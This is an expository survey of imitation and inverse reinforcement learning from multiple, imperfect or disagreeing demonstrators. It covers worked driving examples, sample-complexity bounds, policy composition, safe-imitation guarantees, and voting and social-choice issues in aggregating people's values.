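MAMBA spends as much practice on a hopeless demonstrator as on a promising one. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, introduce MAPS, which instead picks the demonstrator with the highest value of

estimated return + √(2H² ln(2/δ) / n).

Here H is the episode length, n is the number of times MAPS has tried this demonstrator in this state, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The second term favours demonstrators that MAPS has rarely tried in this state, and it shrinks with each trial.

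The number of trials needed to separate two demonstrators grows with one over the square of the difference between them. Suppose the second-best of ten demonstrators trails the best by 1 point and the other eight trail by 10. MAPS can discard those eight quickly, so it needs about a fifth as many trials as choosing demonstrators at random. If all nine trail by 1 point, MAPS saves few trials. Even in that case, Liu and colleagues' upper bounds for the two methods differ by a factor of ten, which suggests their bound for random choice is loose. In their experiments, MAPS outperformed MAMBA in three of four control tasks.

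A version called MAPS-SE also chooses when to hand over control, letting the learner continue until it reaches a state where the chosen demonstrator's value is still uncertain. MAPS-SE improved on MAPS in a simulated running task, but its uncertainty threshold needs careful tuning.

If every demonstrator does badly in some state, f is low there, and a policy can beat it and still be poor. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda et al., 2023) therefore adds the learner's current policy to the set of demonstrators. Once the learner does better than all of them in some state, its own value becomes the baseline there. The resulting lower bound is no worse than MAMBA's, but the learner also has to estimate its own value.

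### With recordings only

Without rewards, the learner can't identify the best demonstrator, so the available guarantees compare the learned policy with whoever provided the demonstrations. Most of these guarantees assume a single expert.

Consider an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and a learner who copies that action wherever it appears in N recorded episodes. The learner can go wrong only in a state that is missing from the recordings. If the expert reaches a state at a given step with probability p, the chance of reaching it there in a new episode, having missed it in all N recordings, is p(1 − p)^N. This is at most about 1/(eN), where e is 2.718. Adding up over |S| states and H steps, and allowing a loss of up to H points after the first mistake, gives an expected shortfall of at most about

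|S|H² / (eN).

With 1,000 states and 60 steps, guaranteeing a shortfall below 1% of the maximum return takes about 2.2 million episodes. Most tasks are easier than this worst case, because the learner can often recover from a mistake. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that no method can improve on |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor in every task, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do during N episodes of practice. If the expert is predictable, knowing in advance how actions change the state reduces the shortfall to the order of |S|H^1.5/N.

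These figures hold even if the expert follows a different rule at each step. If the expert follows the same rule throughout, and it comes from a finite class of candidates, Π, the shortfall is only of the order of H ln|Π| / N, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). An episode twice as long then requires twice as many recordings, not four times as many. This result is for behaviour cloning with the −log π(a | s) penalty.

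#### Experts who vary their actions

An expert who sometimes passes and sometimes waits in the same state is harder to copy than one who always does the same thing, for whom one recording is enough. Estimating that an expert passes 60% of the time, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,400 recordings. In general, with N recordings, the error shrinks with 1/√N instead of the 1/N for a consistent expert. If passing earns H points and waiting earns none, the number of recordings needed to keep the typical error in points the same grows with H². Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for inconsistent experts, but that it can disappear when single actions matter little.

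Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless find that the expected shortfall for varying experts is worse by only a factor of ln N. The two results are compatible because theirs is an average over all the data sets the expert might have produced. The expert may pass 55 times in one set of 100 recordings and 65 times in another. A clone trained on the first set earns too little and one trained on the second earns too much, but these errors cancel on average. An engineer with only one data set doesn't benefit from that averaging.

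#### Why a group looks like one expert

If six of ten predictable drivers always pass and the other four always wait, their pooled recordings look like those of one driver who passes 60% of the time. So disagreement between predictable drivers puts the learner in the harder case. A perfect clone of the pooled data also only matches the drivers' average return, which becomes the benchmark.

The comparison with a single expert isn't exact, because only a policy that uses the full history can act like the same driver throughout an episode. But if each history counts as a separate state, nearly every new episode soon reaches a state missing from the recordings, and the bound of |S|H²/(eN) gives no useful guarantee.

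Recording who drove each episode lets the learner clone each driver separately. With ten predictable drivers, the faster rate applies to each clone, though each is trained on only a tenth of the data. The learner would then have ten good copies but, without rewards, could not tell which one to use.

### When several actions are correct

The guarantees for learning from recordings compare the learner with what people did. Often the learner only needs to do something acceptable, and drivers may disagree because several actions are acceptable. Recordings show only the action somebody chose, not the acceptable alternatives, so this looser goal doesn't necessarily make learning easier.

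*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies single decisions in which each situation has up to ℓ correct answers. It compares three kinds of training data: the full set of correct answers, one correct answer chosen by a demonstrator, and feedback on whether an answer the learner proposes is correct. Demonstrations can be much harder to learn from than either of the others.

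One of their examples translates easily into driving. Suppose one of two things is true:

- Waiting is acceptable in every scene. Passing is acceptable on one side only, and the side varies from scene to scene without any pattern.
- Waiting is never acceptable, but passing on either side always is.

Suppose a driver can wait, pass on the left or pass on the right, and one of two rules holds in every scene. Under the first, waiting is acceptable and so is passing on one side, which is equally likely to be left or right in each scene. Under the second, passing on either side is acceptable and waiting is wrong. If the drivers never wait, their recordings show some passes on each side, which fits both rules, and more recordings of the same kind don't help. In a new scene, waiting is always wrong under the second rule, and choosing a side is wrong half the time under the first. The best compromise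 is to wait with probability 1/3, which is wrong a third of the time under either rule. If the learner were given every acceptable action for one scene, or just told whether waiting was acceptable there, it would know which rule holds. It could then always wait under the first rule or always pass under the second.

Hanneke and colleagues determine exactly when this problem arises. An action that several rules permit is a valid demonstration under each of them, so a learner who sees only such actions has to find answers that satisfy all the rules. Rules can be combined into a new rule that permits exactly the answers they all permit. When the number of possible answers is finite, a class of rules is learnable from demonstrations only if the combinations of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full sets. In the example, the only action both possibilities permit is passing on the correct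 side, and the correct side follows no pattern.

Even when learning is possible, it can be slow. The number of demonstrations needed to reach an error rate of ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, whereas about 1/ε examples are enough if each one lists every correct answer. With three correct answers (ℓ = 3) and a target error rate of 1%, the learner could need a million demonstrations instead of a hundred full lists, ignoring constants and logarithms. The slower rate is a worst case, in which the demonstrator leaves out the most informative answers.

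A varied group of drivers can help here, because one recording of a driver who waits would show that waiting is acceptable everywhere. This works only if all the demonstrations are correct, since the learner would draw the same conclusion from one driver who was wrong to wait.

### With inferred rewards and known shortfalls

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The rewards consistent with the demonstrations form the *feasible set*. Demonstrations from imperfect experts can shrink this set if we know how imperfect those experts are.

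Suppose that waiting behind the van takes 60 seconds, and that passing takes 5 seconds but carries a collision risk whose expected harm is equivalent to x seconds of delay. If an optimal driver passes, x can be anything from 0 to 55. Now suppose another driver always waits, and an instructor knows that this is at most 20 seconds worse than the best action. Passing must then be equivalent to at least 40 seconds of delay, so x is between 35 and 55. The weaker driver's choice, combined with the instructor's bound, rules out more than half of the remaining values.

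Neither driver has to be optimal. If the instructor knows instead that a second imperfect driver, who always passes, loses at most 10 seconds, then passing can cost at most 70, and the feasible set is 35 to 65. In this range, always passing loses at most 10 seconds and always waiting loses at most 20. A policy that passes with probability 2/3 loses at most 6.7 seconds, which is a better guarantee than either driver's.

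For a longer task, the condition on each demonstrator k is

J_π(r) − J_k(r) ≤ m_k for every policy π,

where J_π(r) and J_k(r) are the expected returns of the policy and the demonstrator under the reward r, and m_k is the largest possible shortfall. Each condition removes some rewards. None of them removes a reward of zero everywhere, since no policy falls short under it. Knowing that a demonstrator loses at least a certain amount would remove it.

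The conditions provide little information about dangers that every demonstrator avoids. They limit how good an unvisited state can be, but not how bad. If the state were too good, the demonstrators would lose too much by staying away. The guarantee also fails if a stated limit is wrong. If x is really 80, the driver who always passes loses 25 seconds instead of 10, and the policy that passes two thirds of the time loses 16.7.

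### Why nearly optimal policies can combine badly

Suppose a developer has finished policies instead of recordings. Each policy is nearly optimal for its own reward, and the developer wants a single policy that does well on a weighted average of the rewards. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only the policies can guarantee a good result.

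Language models can be trained to maximise different rewards, each minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a common reference model. If every resulting policy is exactly optimal, the *product rule* gives the optimal policy for the equally weighted average of the rewards under the same penalty. It multiplies the policies' probabilities for each answer, takes the square root (for two policies), and rescales the results to add up to 1.

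The proof uses two policies and three possible answers. The table shows one case from it, rounded.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Second policy | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Best combination if both policies are optimal | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Best combination if both have a small fault | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000005 |

In the last row, each policy has swapped the probabilities of its two unlikely answers. It gives C a probability of 1% and the other policy's favourite a probability of one in a million, when these should be the other way round. Each policy loses only 0.09β from this mistake, because it rarely gives either answer. But the product rule chooses C 83% of the time, because C is the only answer to which neither policy gives a near-zero probability. The resulting loss is 9.7β, about a hundred times the loss from each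 policy's own mistake.

No other rule can avoid this problem. The policies look the same in both cases, so any rule must lose at least 0.82β in one of them. As the unlikely answers become rarer, each policy's own loss approaches zero while this unavoidable loss grows without limit. Sampling more answers from the policies doesn't help, and neither does knowing how close to optimal they are.

The theorem describes a worst case in which the differences between rewards grow without limit. Kurennoy and colleagues also give a condition that prevents the problem. If the product rule never makes an answer more than five times as probable as either policy does, its loss is at most five times the policies' average loss. In the example, that factor is about 83,000. A developer can't confirm the condition just by sampling answers, because the answer with the worst ratio may never appear in the sample.

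The theorem also depends on the policies having different rewards. If they are all nearly optimal for the same reward, the developer can use any of them.

Even with exactly optimal policies, applying the product rule one word at a time can give a different result from applying it to whole answers. Suppose two policies both start an answer with word A 3/8 of the time and word B 5/8 of the time, and they agree on how to continue after A but disagree after B. Applied to whole answers, the product rule chooses each word half the time, because the later disagreement lowers the probability of B. Applied word by word, it doesn't account for that disagreement and chooses B 5/8 of the time. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a way to correct this error by generating several complete answers and choosing among them. Generating more answers brings the result closer to that of the whole-answer rule, which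 is an improvement only if that rule is itself a good way to combine the policies.

### Mistaken and hostile demonstrators

Suppose a tenth of the recordings come from people who might do anything. If 55% of all recorded drivers pass, the honest ones might pass 50% of the time while all the others pass, or 61% of the time while all the others wait. In general, if a share η of the recordings is unreliable, a learner can't distinguish two honest policies when the probability of every possible set of episodes differs by at most η/(1 − η) between them. At η = 1/2 this limit reaches 1, so the learner can't infer anything about the honest drivers from the recordings alone.

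Rewards give much better protection against bad demonstrators. Adding one can't lower max_k V^k(s), the value of the best demonstrator from state s, so if the value estimates are accurate, a hostile demonstrator mainly wastes MAMBA's practice time. Practice can still be dangerous, since MAMBA lets every demonstrator take control.

Errors are also harder to handle when several actions are correct. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study a learner that makes one decision per round, in situations an opponent may choose. They compare its mistakes with the number of rounds in which the best available rule misidentifies the set of correct actions.

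A learner can keep making more mistakes than someone who knew the best rule, however long it continues. Suppose the actions are passing, waiting and turning back, and each of three candidate rules permits a different two of them. The recordings show each action a third of the time. One rule, say "pass or wait", is right whenever the recorded action is one of those two, and in the remaining third of the rounds turning back is the only correct action. Someone who knew this would always pass and be wrong a third of the time. But the recordings would look the same if either of the other rules were the best one. Whatever the learner does, it is wrong in at least 4/9 of the rounds under one of the three possibilities, which is at least one extra mistake every nine rounds.

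Telling a learner whether its own action was acceptable can help more than any number of additional recordings. Pour and colleagues prove that with this added feedback, the number of extra mistakes grows only slightly faster than √T over T rounds, so the average per round approaches zero. If the learner sees every acceptable action, the total stays below a constant for some classes of rules.

### Keeping rare events rare

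A policy can have a high return and still do something that no demonstrator would have done, so a guarantee about the return may not be enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid accidents. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, guarantee instead that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, it remains unlikely with their imitator in control. The guarantee doesn't require a reward, a list of dangerous events or an environment that restarts after a mistake.

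The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one model gives the demonstrator a 90% chance of passing a van and a 10% chance of waiting, and another gives 50% for each. The imitator then passes with a probability of 50%, waits with 10% and asks with 40%. Each answer helps it rule out wrong models, so it asks less often over time.

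A short calculation shows why this limits harm. Let θ be the probability of asking. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Requests for help add at most θ times the demonstrator's own probability. Every action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control. Multiplying over a whole run makes any event at most

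exp(θ₁ + θ₂ + …)

times as likely. If the probabilities of asking always add up to 3 or less, a collision is at most 20 times as likely as under the demonstrator. For an event with a probability of one in a million that is still reassuring, but for one in 50 it is not much of a promise.

The set also has to keep the true model. If that model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and the imitator discards models only when their weight falls below 1 in 100,000, the chance of ever discarding the true model is at most 1%. If no model in the initial set describes the demonstrator accurately, the guarantee doesn't apply.

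#### With many demonstrators

The guarantee still holds if a randomly chosen person answers each request, but the demonstrator is then the whole group. For example, a group might have nine careful drivers and one reckless one. If a different person may answer each request, the imitator is compared with a run in which the drivers keep changing places. The chance of a collision in that run could be higher or lower than the average of the ten drivers' individual chances, which is what it would be if one of them, picked at random, drove the whole run. The imitator is not guaranteed to be as safe as the nine careful drivers.

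A stricter imitator could give each action the lowest probability it has for any driver under any plausible model. The probability that it takes an action without asking would then never exceed the probability that the most reluctant driver takes it. But if six drivers always pass a parked van and four always wait, the lowest probability is zero for both actions, so the imitator asks every time it meets one. Learning more about the drivers doesn't reduce these requests, because the drivers really do disagree, and someone still has to decide whose answer counts.

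Switching between demonstrators can remove the protection. At the blind bend, each of the three drivers takes exactly one precaution. A max-following policy could follow the second driver where the first would sound the horn, then the third where the second would flash the headlights, and then the first again where the third would listen. It would then take no precautions, though no driver ever skips all of them. If the reward doesn't count precautions, the policy's return can still be at least as high as every driver's, as the theorem guarantees.

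## What if the demonstrators want different things?

Methods that estimate skill assume that all the demonstrators are trying to do the same thing. If some want something else, these methods treat the difference as incompetence. Suppose eight of ten drivers always pass the parked van, and the other two always wait because they consider a collision much worse than the others do. ILEED fits these recordings best by making "pass" the best policy and giving the eight drivers an expertise level of 1 and the two cautious drivers a level of 0, as if those two acted at random, even though they are as consistent as the others. If ILEED gives each driver one level for all states, the cautious drivers' recordings also have no influence on the learned policy at the roundabout, where they may be the best drivers in the group.

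The outcome depends only on how many demonstrators are in each group. With eight cautious drivers and two quick ones, ILEED would rate the quick ones at 0. IRLEED, the method by Beliaev and Pedarsani, can represent a consistent difference, but it treats the difference as one person's error about a shared reward. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. No such limit is correct for the cautious drivers, because they fall short only by other people's standards.

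### Evidence that could separate values from errors

An engineer who can do more than watch recordings can check whether a driver makes the same choice on another day, tell the driver the true risk, and ask for the driver's reasons. The four drivers waited behind the van for different reasons, so they should respond differently to these tests.

| Why the driver waited | On another day | After learning the true risk | Reason given |
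|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled while trying to pass | Passes | Passes | "I stalled" |
| Overestimated the risk | Waits | Passes | "It's too dangerous" |
| Saw a cyclist from a high cab | Passes if no cyclist is coming | Still waits if one is | "There was a cyclist" |
| Minds collisions more | Waits | Still waits | "No delay is worth that risk" |

Repeated demonstrations identify the slip but don't distinguish the misjudging driver from the cautious one. Giving both drivers accurate information can distinguish them, because it corrects the misjudging driver's estimate without changing the cautious driver's preference. Sharing information first also removes disagreements that have nothing to do with values. In HealthBench, for example, physicians disagreed more often about conversations with missing context. But a driver may not believe the information, or may pass just to please the person who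 supplied it.

People's values are also less steady than the table suggests. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as life years gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison.

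The upper figure is high. The study measures stability by how often people give their own most common answer, and someone who flipped a coin at each of six showings would depart from that answer only about 34% of the time on average. People changed their answers most on comparisons that their other choices implied were close, as expected if they found the two patients almost equally deserving. A changed answer therefore needn't be a mistake.

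Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to change at random. Relying on fewer features could come from reflection or from boredom, and the choices alone don't show which. A learner has good reason to follow the change only if it came from reflection. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had already warned that such instability could put AI tools out of line with the values they are meant to follow.

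Asking demonstrators for their reasons can change their answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that in interviews about kidney decisions, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it, two of them when asked why dependents mattered. Another four wanted more information and thought it might change their judgement. An engineer who asks for reasons may therefore get a more considered view than the one behind the recorded demonstration. That view may be better to learn, but it doesn't explain why the person originally acted that way.

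### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching people in more situations can't solve the problem in general. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and many pairs produce the same one:

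- The person wants exactly what they do, and acts on it perfectly.
- The person wants nothing, and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants the opposite, and always chooses the worst way of getting it.

Recordings of a cautious driver don't rule out that the driver wants a collision but is very bad at causing one, though nobody would believe this. Any reward can explain any policy if we assume nothing about the planner, the process that turns a reward into behavior. Without such assumptions, whatever the learner does could result in at least half the largest possible loss.

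Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour favours the wrong explanations. The explanation that people want exactly what they do is barely longer than a description of their behaviour, while a realistic account of their biases is long. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the language used.

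Under this result, inference is still possible, but it requires assumptions about people that the recordings can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One example is that a driver who changes course on learning the true risk had made a mistake. Trusting what people say about their reasons also requires such an assumption, since speech is also behaviour.

### When voting and adding points disagree

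Suppose the tests show that the disagreement is about values. Three people share a car that can follow a brisk policy or a patient one. Two prefer the brisk policy by 1 point each, and the third prefers the patient policy by 5. The brisk policy wins a vote two to one, but the patient policy wins 5 to 2 if we add the points.

Adding people's points makes sense only if a point means the same thing for everyone. Someone who multiplied all their rewards by five would behave as before, so the engineer can't tell from recordings whose preference is stronger. If the engineer divided the third person's points by five, the brisk policy would win by 2 to 1. Measuring everything in seconds of delay doesn't help, because a minute may matter more to one person than to another.

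One common remedy is to rescale each person's points so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. With two policies, this turns the sum into a vote. With more, the result depends on which policies are included. If the engineer adds a reckless policy that the third person rates 45 points below the brisk one, the gap between that person's brisk and patient scores shrinks from 1 to 0.1.

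Voting has its own problem once there are three options. Suppose the three people rank the car's options behind the van as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Pass | Wait | Turn back |
| Second person | Wait | Turn back | Pass |
| Third person | Turn back | Pass | Wait |

Two of the three people prefer passing to waiting, two prefer waiting to turning back, and two prefer turning back to passing. So whatever the car does, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

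The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully escape such problems. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
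- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Reasonable group decisions are still possible despite the theorem. The *Borda count*, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it, violates the second condition. In the example, it produces a three-way tie. Cycles can't occur if people disagree only about a single quantity, such as how much room to leave, and each prefers gaps closer to their own ideal. With an odd number of people, the median ideal gap then beats every other gap in a vote. Adding points also avoids the theorem's limits because it uses more than rankings, but only if the points are comparable between people.

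Researchers have proposed several ways of learning from people with different rewards, which handle these difficulties differently.

| Approach | Whose values count | Different scales |
|---|---|---|
| A shared reward with noise | All chosen demonstrators, equally, as clues to one reward | Each person's behaviour counts once, however strong the preference |
| Voting over policies | Everyone on the list, equally | Only each person's ranking of policies matters |
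| Separate policies | Each person or group, for their own policy | Nobody compares people |
| Strategic demonstrators | Everyone, through the sum of their rewards | The method assumes that the scales are comparable |

### Treating values as noise around a shared reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that people's rewards differ only slightly. Each reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and comfort. Demonstrator i acts optimally for the weights w* + ηᵢ, where w* is common to everyone and ηᵢ is random. Noothigattu and colleagues borrow a justification from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. On this view, people share a set of moral rules and depart from them because of things like distraction and limited memory.

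Under this assumption, an engineer can run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data. Two well-known algorithms find a policy whose average features match those in the recordings. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, this policy earns about as much under w* as the average demonstrator. That is nearly optimal if the noise is small, but adding demonstrators doesn't close the remaining gap. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With five features and each reward counting 10% less than the one before, its formula calls for about 133,000 demonstrators for the policy to come within 1 point of the average demonstrator with 95% confidence, on a scale from roughly −22 to 22.

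A learner can sometimes do better by inferring which shared weights would produce the observed mix of choices. Suppose the shared reward gives speed and comfort a weight of 1 each, and three routes score as follows.

| Route | Speed | Comfort | Shared reward | Share of people choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Fast | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Comfortable | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 39% |

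The shares in the last column follow if each person's two weights vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The best route is the least popular because most people give more weight to one factor than the other, so a vote would not select it. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their algorithm on similar choices by 500 simulated people. It reliably found the best option in many settings where the most popular option was always wrong.

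However, the algorithm handles only single decisions, and it must be given the features and the noise distribution. Even then, the demonstrators' choices don't always determine which action is best. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a task with four features in which a third of people choose each action under either of two sets of shared weights, but the best action depends on which set is correct. No method can be sure of beating the average demonstrator on this task, even with unlimited data.

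The main objection is to the assumption that demonstrators' differences are noise around a shared centre. If half the drivers care only about speed and half only about comfort, the estimated centre is a driver who cares about both, and there may be no such driver. The method would treat each camp's values as noise, much as skill estimation does. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be undesirable if the group's values aren't centred on a reasonable moral system. Whoever recruits the demonstrators therefore largely decides what that centre is.

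### Voting over policies

Alamdari and colleagues allow each person to have a different reward. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so that all possible policies together form a geometric shape. For each person, they score a policy by the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes no better. Doubling a person's rewards doesn't change this score, so there is no need to compare reward scales between people. The score also makes voting rules usable when there are infinitely many policies.

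For the three people sharing a car, the outcome still depends heavily on the rule. Suppose that at the start of each trip the car picks the brisk policy with probability x and the patient one otherwise. The two people who prefer the brisk policy then like this arrangement at least as much as a fraction x of the alternatives, and the third person likes it at least as much as a fraction 1 − x.

| Rule | What it does | Chance of the brisk policy |
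|---|---|---|
| Adding points | Maximises total points | 0 |
| Borda count | Maximises the sum of the fractions | 1 |
| Max-quantile | Maximises the smallest fraction | 1/2 |
| Proportional veto | Lets any third of the people veto a third of the policies, and so on | 2/3 |

Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every demonstrator likes at least as much as a fraction 1/e, or about 37%, of all possible policies. They favour the max-quantile rule, which finds the policy with the highest such guaranteed fraction.

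Their experiment simulated an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse. Inequality between the agents, measured by the Gini index (0 means that everyone does equally well), was 0.44 when the inspector maximised total reward, 0.29 when the inspector put the worst-off agent first, and 0.02 under both the Borda and max-quantile rules. But the researchers had multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor, which could make one agent's rewards 20 times as large as another's, so rules that compare raw rewards were bound to look unfair. If an incident really did hurt one agent 20 times as much, ignoring that would be a fault in the Borda and max-quantile rules.

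Measuring by volume also makes the result depend on how finely the engineer describes each kind of action, which is an arbitrary choice. Suppose the engineer lists a second patient policy that differs from the first only in when the car signals, which none of the three people care about. Patient policies now fill more of the volume, so the max-quantile rule's chance of choosing the brisk policy falls from 50% to 29%, and the veto rule's falls from 67% to 42%, although nobody's values have changed. An engineer could tilt the result this way without meaning to.

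Computing the result can also be hard. Finding the policy that the largest number of people like best is intractable in general, even approximately, under standard assumptions. In the warehouse tests, with 243 states and up to ten agents, every rule took less than ten minutes after up to two hours of preparation. Alamdari and colleagues say going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will need better algorithms.

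### Keeping separate policies

If each driver has their own car, there may be no need for a compromise. InfoGAIL, a 2017 extension of the imitation method GAIL, gives the policy an extra input that represents a hidden style. A second network predicts the style from the resulting behaviour, and the policy is rewarded when the prediction is correct, which encourages it to behave differently for each style. The recordings don't need to be labelled by driver. But a style may not reflect what a driver values. One might pick out drivers who pass on the left, and another might pick out novices. Someone still has to inspect the styles and choose one.

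Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the differences easier to interpret. They assume that people agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. Suppose a short city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who weighs efficiency twice as heavily, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so this person takes the slower motorway despite caring more about efficiency.

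The method first learns what each value means from comparisons of trajectories, then infers a person's weights from their behaviour. In a simulated firefighting task, it recovered the weights almost exactly. On a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments, it reproduced simulated drivers' routes but sometimes got their weights wrong. For a driver who gave sustainability no weight, it inferred a weight of 15%, because driving on the faster roads on this map also uses less fuel. The error is harmless on this map, but it could matter in a city where driving on the faster roads uses more fuel.

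In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group people who give similar weights to the same values and learn one policy per group. Each person says which of two trajectories they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The method then alternates between assigning people to groups and updating the groups' weights, and it collects new preferences about the policies it is learning.

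In the firefighting task, 15 simulated people shared five sets of weights, and the method usually found four groups. Each group's weights predicted 96.8% of its members' preferences on average, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights, the method found four to six groups and predicted 90.8% of preferences. The two most similar groups in that task disagreed on 4.4% of comparisons. Since the groups' weights mispredicted 9.2% of their own members' preferences, the boundary between those two groups may not be meaningful.

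Both papers simulate people who choose according to their values, apart from some random actions. Neither includes a person who consistently misjudges risk. Their methods would assign the misjudging driver a high weight on safety and produce a car that waits behind vans for no good reason, which is the opposite of the mistake that skill estimation makes.

Learning a separate policy for each group of demonstrators avoids conflicts only between people who don't have to share an outcome. A car that learned from brisk drivers still passes close to cyclists, who gave no demonstrations and belong to no group. Two passengers with different values can't each have their own policy in the same car.

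### Demonstrators who act strategically

People who know that their recordings will shape a shared policy have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a car learns how much room to leave by averaging three drivers' gaps. Two leave 1 metre. The third wants the car to leave 1.3 metres, but demonstrating that gap honestly would bring the average to only 1.1. By leaving 1.9 metres instead, the third driver raises the average to 1.3.

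*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can quickly find such a demonstration for any method that matches average features, including the kind Noothigattu and colleagues recommend. The paper extends assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose reward it has to infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) predicts that even a person with nobody to outmanoeuvre will depart from their best action to teach the robot. An odd demonstration can therefore reflect an attempt to teach, a mistake or different values.

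Taking the median gap would remove the third driver's incentive to exaggerate, because the median stays at 1 metre however far the driver exaggerates. This works when people disagree about one quantity. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, in general, the only rules nobody can manipulate are unattractive. Each is a lottery over rules that allow just two outcomes and rules under which one person decides. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for their voting rules. They think manipulation would be difficult in practice if the learner infers rewards from behaviour, since a person would have to act so that the inferred reward tilts the vote in their favour. The speed of Fickinger and colleagues' algorithm gives some reason to doubt this, although they tested it on feature matching and not on those voting rules.

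Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator. Suppose a person counts the direct result of their own action β times as much as the result of the robot's. With one decision each and whole-number rewards from 0 to M, a person who doesn't choose their favourite action loses at least β points and gains at most M by influencing the robot, so honesty is best when β is greater than M. The researchers state the same condition for longer tasks, but there the robot's behaviour can be worth M points at every step, so β seems to need to be larger. Smaller values of β still help. When three people vote on three options and ties break at random, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically if β is 0, and a ninth do if β is 1.

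One reason to prefer recordings of people driving themselves to work over recordings made for a study is that commuters bear the consequences of how they drive. A commuter who leaves 1.9 metres on a narrow street may hit the opposite kerb, while a volunteer who does the same in a simulator loses nothing. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to post racist comments. They would probably have behaved differently if Tay had been learning from their work accounts, where such posts could have got them into trouble.

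Even honest demonstrations don't reveal enough to maximise the total reward. Suppose one person rates three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another rates them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot work with people in turn and reward each person only the first time they choose a given action, so that they move on to their second choice. This reveals the order of each person's preferences and limits how far the robot's choice can fall short of the best total. Adding up the ratings still assumes that one person's 0.6 is worth the same as another's.
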